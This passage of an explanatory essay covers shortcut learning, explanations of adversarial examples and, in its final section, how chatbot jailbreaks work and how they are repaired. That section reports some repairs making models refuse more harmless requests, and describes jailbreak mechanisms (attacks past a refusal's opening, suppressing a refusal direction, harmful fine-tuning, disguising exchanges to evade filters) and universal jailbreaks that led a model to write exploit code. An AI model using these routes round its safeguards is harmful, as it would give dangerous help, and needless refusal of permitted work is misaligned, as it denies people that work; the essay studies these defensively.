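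A shortcut that nobody has identified is even harder to repair, because there are no labeled groups to balance. Delzer and Bender tried to produce group labels automatically by clustering the network's heat maps. In four of their nine datasets the labels were too poor to use, and some of the others took so much tuning that the researchers doubted whether someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut could have done it. Automated methods such as *SPELUNKA* (2026) search for unanticipated cues, but the network still has to be repaired afterwards.

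*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues that, for models that handle both images and text, greater size alone does not remove the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested such models on a wide range of misleading cues, and the best scored 37.9%, though those models are well behind the ones of late 2026. The paper also points out that earlier repairs typically required knowing the misleading cue in advance.

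Shortcuts can also interact. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds its strength to the score if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The network is right when the total is above zero. Suppose the bird has strength 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. When only the background points to the wrong answer, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the network is right. If a developer then removes the network's reliance on the watermark, the watermark no longer offsets the background, so the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the network is wrong. If the developer removes the background's influence instead, the total is at least 3 − 2 = 1, so the network is right on every group even though it still uses the watermark.

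Real networks behaved similarly. On the Waterbirds dataset with an added watermark, removing the watermark's influence reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi dealt with both cues. In another test, with eight planted shortcuts, repairing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

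Useful examples are scarce in the UrbanCars benchmark. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and a nearby object each independently match the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20. In Alavi's rerun, Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap caused by the background but widened the gap caused by the object to 16.4 points.

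These tests all use groups that the developer has already seen, but a new hospital may differ in ways that no training group covers. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared plain training with eight methods designed for unseen domains. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They trained 45,900 networks in all, hiding one domain at a time, training on the rest and testing on the hidden one. No method beat carefully tuned plain training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best specialised method 67.2% and Group DRO 65.5%.

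These methods had labels for each image's domain, but no information about which cue would stop working in the hidden domain. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a related explanation for the contrast with Waterbirds. The shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA are simple and shift strongly between groups, which suits group-based repairs, while the differences between DomainBed's domains are subtler and involve many features at once.

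Results from 2026 qualify the DomainBed finding but don't overturn it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages across four of the collections of 59.8% for plain training and 61.9% for SAGM, a specialised method. Plain training with a newer type of network also averaged 61.9%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a new method gained 2 to 4 points when most of the network stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the new method scored 95.0% and plain training 95.1%, though such high scores left little room for improvement.

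Repairs can work less well when the makeup of a familiar group shifts after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group at test time, and most existing repairs lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

Results on one DomainBed collection suggest that what was missing was information about the new domain. The collection consists of coloured digits, and the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training domains, invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for cues that hold in every domain, scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. When they instead compared 20 settings on images from the new domain, invariant risk minimisation rose to 70.2% and plain training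 to 58.5%.

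## Why do adversarial examples remain after several explanations?

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on backgrounds can collect photographs in which the background doesn't predict the label. Developers can't balance the data this way against adversarial examples, because an attacker calculates a new change for each image. Researchers have proposed many explanations since Szegedy and colleagues reported the problem in 2013, and this section covers four of them. None has led to a full repair, even for classifiers that sort tiny photographs into ten classes. The problem also affects deployed products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques known for years to mislead commercial models that handle images and text.

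### Many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

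ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If m is 0.1 and ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from dark to bright, the score moves by about 9.6. If the score is the log-odds of a class, that is enough to raise the probability of the class from 0.8% to 99.2%.

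Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of weights. If every weight has size 0.1, these changes typically move the score by only about 0.17. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did far less harm than targeted changes.

Neural networks are not linear overall, but developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. To test the explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues treated a network as if it were linear around each image. They calculated once how the loss would respond to each pixel, and then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss:

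r = ε · sign(∂ℓ/∂x)

This one-step attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, so the explanation had correctly predicted how networks would behave on new inputs. It could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

The explanation was less useful for redesigning networks. It implied that less linear networks would resist attack, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried units that respond only to inputs near a particular point. A shallow network of these units still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, though its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Deeper networks that were nonlinear enough to resist attack could not fit their training data.

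Linearity also cannot be the whole cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the slopes at each one. If a network were linear around each image, the slopes would not change and recalculating them would not help.

### Patterns that predict but break

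Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and they call a useful feature "non-robust" if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation with a small change to the image. A cat's ears are hard to remove with a tiny change, but a faint pattern in the pixels may be easy to replace. Ordinary training does not favor the ears if the pattern predicts the label equally well.

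To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a random class, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and made that class the new label. A photograph might still look like a dog to a person but have the label "cat".

A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled photographs correctly classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled ones, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The visible content of the training photographs had almost no connection to their labels, so the new network must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned helped it to recognise real cats.

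One possible objection is that the alterations added faint traces of visible features, such as the outline of an ear. In a second version of the experiment, all photographs of one class got the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly.

On this account, adversarial examples exploit something like the shortcuts of the previous section. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept the comparison but doubt that fragile features are of much use outside ordinary classifier training. They made images that contained only fragile or only robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which did not use labels. In one of these three, the network had to fill in hidden patches of an image.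 They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was on top of each network, compared with one on top of a network trained the same way on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the normal accuracy under their worst training method, and fragile features kept 31% under theirs.

The two papers agree that ordinary classifiers can learn from fragile features, but they disagree about how well removing those features from the training data works as a repair. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. If fragile features in the data were the only cause of adversarial examples, cleaning the data would be enough to prevent them. Li and colleagues found that this robustness was limited under stronger attacks and nearly vanished under the other training methods. Making the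 cleaned data also required a network that was already robust. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes.

### Features that share space

A third explanation is based on superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer that outputs 500 numbers can keep at most 500 features completely separate. If it stores more, some have to overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This usually does little harm, because only a few features are active on any normal input.

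An attacker can activate many at once. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction in the layer. A later layer that looks for feature j then reads

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 100 of them each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If the attacker activates each of the 100 at strength 0.1, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present.

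Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. They used toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them, and they controlled the amount of superposition by making the features rarer or more common in the data. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability at one particular arrangement of the features. Conversely, training the toy networks on attacks reduced their superposition.

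The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained on attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition from how accurately a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, could reconstruct each network's activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. But they acknowledge that they could not control superposition in real networks, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a network robust.

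Their measure is also uncertain, because a good score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a direct intervention by narrowing the layer just before a classifier's output. In a toy network with as many dimensions as classes, the classes did not overlap and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In narrower toy networks, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps.

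Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with ten classes. When the narrow layer had only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

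### Class regions that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They consider all the possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sample these images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network classifies the result as a cat with that confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied along roughly 10 to 20, depending on the measure.

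A high-dimensional region passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region is about 500 if the region has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. A small change could therefore move a photograph of a dog into the "cat" region.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks. As predicted, the more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. People could recognise a horse or a dog in samples from a few of the smallest regions, while samples from the larger ones looked like noise.

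This evidence is correlational, because nobody in the study shrank a region directly to see whether robustness improved. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise, and pure noise varies along every dimension. A high dimension count may then partly be another measure of how easily the network is fooled.

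The four explanations are compatible. For example, a network could learn fragile features because they predict the labels, and store those features in overlapping directions because it has little room. But the explanations suggest different repairs.

| Explanation | Repair it suggests | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Use less linear networks | The networks that resisted attack did not train well |
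| Fragile features | Remove them from the training data | Limited robustness under strong attacks |
| Superposition | Give features separate directions | Works in toy networks; Gorton and Lewis had no way to do it in real ones |
| Oversized class regions | Train networks to have smaller regions | Salvatore and colleagues did not test this directly |

### Training on attacks

The most successful repair, adversarial training, does not depend on any of these being right. It replaces the ordinary average loss with

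min_w (1/n) Σ max_{|r_i| ≤ ε} ℓ(f_w(x_i + r_i), y_i)

Here n is again the number of training images, and r_i is a change to image x_i that moves no pixel by more than ε. For each image, the algorithm searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually in about ten small steps. At each step, it recalculates the slopes and undoes any part of the change that exceeds ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images and repeats the process with the updated network.

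Group DRO, which repairs shortcuts by training on the worst group, has the same min-max form as adversarial training. But Group DRO needs a developer to list the groups, whereas adversarial training finds the worst changes automatically. For adversarial training, the developer has to decide what kinds of change an attacker can make, which requires knowing what triggers the failure but not why those changes work.

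The linear explanation helped make adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples, but finding each example took a slow search. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack needed only one calculation of the slopes. Training on its examples reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or higher, which fits the explanation, since random changes mostly cancel out.

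How much credit the explanation deserves is debatable. The older search also followed slopes, so someone might have tried a single step without the explanation, just to save time. The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the kind of attack used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2018 paper whose approach later work followed, went back to attacks with several steps.

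### Where the gains came from

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on CIFAR-10. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks of a given size. Here, an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026, when the top entry was still a model from 2024.

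| Year | Network | Extra training images | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Medium | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Medium | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2022 | Medium | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 2020 | Large | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Large | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | Large | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
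| 2023 | Large | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Larger | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Every entry below the first row trains on attacks. That change alone raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.04%. The 2018 and 2022 entries use the same network design and no extra data, so the 14-point gain between them came from better training procedures. Extra data helped about as much. Among entries with the same large network, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% without extra images to 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones, although the training procedures also differed somewhat. The 2023 entry beat an earlier one that used twice as many synthetic images, probably in part because its images came from a better generator.

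Larger networks helped mainly when there was enough data. Without extra images, the large network from 2020 did no better than the medium one from 2022. But with the same 100 million synthetic images, a small network scored 58.50% and the large one 66.10%.

The top entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from these quantities. From these, they found that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. With the same computing budget as the 2023 entry, a network less than a third the size scored 71.59%. This was useful understanding of how the repair responds to resources, but it didn't explain why the failure occurs.

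Theory also contributed in other ways. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simplified setting, learning to classify robustly takes far more examples than learning to classify normally. This result came before most of the gains from extra data and may have encouraged researchers to look for them. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a training loss from a 2019 paper on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. RobustBench lists that paper's own entry at 53.08%, nine points above the 2018 method with the same network design, though the attack limit for the 2019 entry was very slightly smaller.

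None of these contributions required agreement on why adversarial examples exist. The repair needed a precise description of the attack, and then better training, more data and larger networks. The four explanations therefore give the thesis only modest support here. Their clearest contribution was the one-step attack, which takes little compute.

### Wrong, too costly to use, or too much to ask?

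The explanations are certainly incomplete. Linearity does not explain why multi-step attacks work better than one-step attacks, and the evidence for superposition and oversized regions is weakest in real networks. A defender of the thesis could argue that robust accuracy has stalled below 75% because the explanations are wrong. But two of them passed the test proposed earlier by predicting a model's behaviour before anyone attempted a repair. Linearity predicted that one-step attacks would work, and the theory of fragile features predicted that a network could learn from photographs with apparently wrong labels. The repairs these two explanations suggested still fell short, which counts against the usefulness of understanding in this case.

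Several causes could also operate at once. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. Removing one cause would still leave an attacker the others, so each explanation could be correct even though no repair based on it alone succeeded.

Adversarial examples may also remain because removing their proposed causes would make networks worse in other ways. Linear parts make networks easy to train, fragile features help them classify normal images, and superposition lets them store more features. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network would have to give up some capacity.

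The leaderboard suggests that the loss of accuracy, at least, is not fixed. Between 2018 and 2024, accuracy on normal images rose from 87.14% to 93.68% while robust accuracy also rose. The 2024 figure is about a point below that of the ordinary network in the table, although the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100%. Robust networks now lose less accuracy but need more data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their methods would need roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations to match people, about a billion times as many as they used to train their best network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

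The standard may also be too strict. A change of 8/255 per pixel value can alter a tiny photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, then a leading AI model, tried to classify those 2,629. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly appeared to show the wrong object.

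Assuming people would classify all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers' formulas predict a similar limit, about 90%, for networks with unlimited data and computation. Perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark is therefore probably impossible, and a score of 73.71% is closer to the achievable maximum than it appears.

But this accounts for only part of the shortfall. With the invalid images removed, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%, a gap of 17 points. The study was small, and the attacks were aimed at the network, so people might have done worse against attacks designed for them. An overly strict standard also cannot explain why ordinary networks score zero, because people can still easily recognise most of the images that fool these networks.

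Adversarial examples probably remain for all three reasons. The standard is too strict for some images, the known repair takes a lot of compute, and no explanation yet covers enough of the problem to suggest a repair that takes less. How much each reason matters is unclear, because adversarial training changes a network's features, overlaps and class regions at once. A correlation between any one of these and robustness therefore cannot show which change made the network robust.

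Researchers could test each explanation by altering only its proposed cause in a real network. For example, they could reduce superposition, or shrink the class regions, without training on attacks. If robustness did not improve, that explanation would be wrong or would describe only a minor cause. If robustness improved but the network always lost the same amount of accuracy, even when it was larger and trained on more data, the cause would be real and the loss of accuracy unavoidable.

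Testing the standard would take a different experiment, with a larger, independent group of people checking whether each attacked image still deserves its label. If networks matched people on the images that passed, the benchmark's remaining errors would come from the standard. If networks still fell well short, as the small study suggests they would, they would have a real failure to repair.

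## Are repairs of jailbreaks patches or cures?

Adversarial training works for images partly because the developer can set a limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a user can type anything. Training a model to refuse every jailbreak collected so far is a patch, because the developer still doesn't know how the model will respond to the next one. A cure would remove whatever makes jailbreaks possible, so that ones nobody has tried would fail too.

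### Gaps in refusal training

Developers train a chatbot first to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two faults in this process. The first is competing objectives, which arise because training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and obeying instructions as well as for refusing. An attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than developers use to teach it refusal, so it can follow some kinds of request that refusal training never covered.

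Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to design new attacks. They used 317 harmful requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, normally refused. Their best attacks worked on 93% of the requests to GPT-4 and 89% of those to Claude, while the best jailbreak from the internet worked on 86% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude. The explanation helped people find failures, which counts against the thesis. Users had already found many jailbreaks by trial and error, but the popular ones almost never worked on Claude.

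Claude's resistance to that public jailbreak was a patch. The jailbreak used role play, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. It had apparently learned to refuse that format, and attacks in other formats still worked.

The two causes suggest different repairs. For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues propose teaching a model human values from the first stage of training. For mismatched generalisation, they call for safeguards as sophisticated as the model. They doubt that larger models will solve either problem, since GPT-4 understood and answered some disguised requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine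 techniques the model resists individually.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific cause. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a harmful reply is therefore a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) · P(harmful rest | harmful opening)

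Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. Harmful replies fall from 45% to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the reply past its opening, the model will probably still give the harmful answer.

Real models behave much like this. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. So a model can appear safe after learning little more than how to begin its replies. The safety-trained version opened 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and its predictions differed from those of the version without safety training mainly in the first few tokens.

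Qi and colleagues compare this to a shortcut, and it results from the training data. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. A model that always opens with a refusal is also never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. The repair follows directly from this explanation. The researchers made 256 examples in which a reply starts harmful and then switches to a refusal, and trained the model on these together with ordinary instructions.

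| Type of attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the opening of the reply | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
| Automated search for wording (two sets of requests) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Sampling replies with altered settings (two sets of requests) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The repair only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. It did very well against attacks that get past the opening, but the new training examples closely resembled those attacks. The automated searches are a better test of whether the repair generalises, and they still succeeded nearly one time in five. They aimed only for a compliant opening, so an adaptive attack, designed for the repaired model, might have done better.

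Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the repair, so Qi and colleagues tried a second repair that limits how far fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9% without the limit, but only to 4.6% with it. A company can impose the limit when it fine-tunes a model for customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

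Later researchers have extended refusal beyond the start of the reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard training method, and the effect lasted well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can show that a reply is harmful even when it is already long. So the model seems to have the information it needs to refuse, but doesn't use it.

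### Refusal along one direction

A third explanation concerns how a model represents harmful requests internally. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models often depends on a single direction in the activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used this direction to explain jailbreaks. They calculated it by subtracting one average from another:

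r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

Four different kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction, so that the rest of the network received activations more like those for a harmless request. To test whether this shift made the jailbreaks work, the researchers reset the activations along r to their usual level for harmful requests. The jailbreaks then mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence than most explanations of adversarial examples have for real networks, because the researchers changed only the proposed cause and the failure mostly disappeared.

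Their repair, called ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when this signal is missing. During training it removes the part of the activations a that lies along r:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

Here u is r scaled to length 1. The model has to learn to recognise harm from other evidence. After training, the developers do not change the activations.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column counts the forward and backward passes through the network that each training step needs.

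| Training | Automated search | Rewording by another model | Removing the direction | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | none |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 2 |
| Adversarial training on altered inputs | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data as ReFAT and barely helped, so by the counterfactual test the explanation did contribute to the repair. ReFAT's advantage over adversarial training was smaller. Adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes without using the refusal direction, did about as well as ReFAT against automated search but worse against the other two attacks, and it took roughly nine times as many passes. Part of the benefit of understanding was a way to simulate attacks with less computation, as with the linear explanation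 of adversarial examples.

Some attacks still worked on the repaired model, especially those that led it to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from instructions in standard English, and they suggest using more varied instructions. Their repair seems to have the same problem that Wei and colleagues had found in safety training, which covers less than the model can understand.

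A repair based on knowing the mechanism can also be a patch. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) located the components that made four models vulnerable to one known kind of rewording, and used them to guide retraining. The attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 42% to 8%, but the model then refused 66.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 28.9%.

### Filters around the model

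Qi, Yu, Park and their colleagues tested their repairs on small open models far behind the best of late 2026. The best-documented defence of a leading commercial model, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds filters around the model and leaves its own refusals unchanged. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many requests and replies of each kind. Developers translate some into other languages, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train classifiers on the results to block forbidden content.

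In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. It withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests.

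One of the filters checked requests and the other checked replies. Further testing showed that attackers could evade both by disguising an exchange so that neither half looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single filter that checks the reply together with the request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, less than half the rate. Understanding the filters' weakness guided this repair, but the researchers did not need to know why the model itself would answer harmful requests.

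The new filter cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers added a cheaper first check. The final system starts with a probe, which calculates a score from the activations a that the model has already produced while writing its reply:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b from exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. If the score is high, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier, which judges it together with the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

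The probe reads the model's internals, but its developers don't need to know what the weights in w represent or why the model fails to refuse. The probe may still partly provide the safeguards that Wei and colleagues called for, because it works with whatever the main model has computed, whereas a separate, weaker filter can miss a disguised request that the main model can interpret.

The test results are encouraging but less conclusive than they seem. At the old system's rate of 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in the 198,000 attempts on the final system. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, which had two stages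 but no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them became much harder for some models. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to obtain answers about biological misuse from one leading model. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

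That comparison involves only two models and one of the most heavily defended topics. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent models, and a model that was well defended on biology could be poorly defended on other topics. More capable models were hardly any safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

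In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI found a similar divide. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological or cyber threats. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding one.

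The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the institute reported, and says it also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute's experts could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI combined published ones, which is probably part of why their results differ. Patches would produce this difference, since they work best against attacks the developer has already seen. But the results may also differ because OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between the two sets of tests.

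Sometimes nobody outside the company can confirm that a patch works. UK AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem then prevented the institute from verifying OpenAI's patch.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how much a single narrow jailbreak can matter. On June 12, 2026, days after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company had to disable the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards, according to The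 Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Lacsina points out in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed, so this was a patch in the strict sense. The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

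### Is a higher cost to attackers a repair?

None of these repairs is a cure. Qi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues changed the model itself, and their repairs worked against some attacks that were not in the training data, but attackers still succeeded too often. Filters leave the model able to give the harmful answer if an exchange gets past them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is closer to a cure, because a jailbroken model would then lack the knowledge to give a harmful answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove one ability without harming others. Doing so would be especially difficult in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

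A patch can still be a repair, because a repair only has to make the failure less frequent. How often jailbreaks happen depends on how hard people try. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat instead of ten minutes will stop most casual users, even if an expert can still get through. The main objection is that one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and everyone else can then use it with almost no effort.

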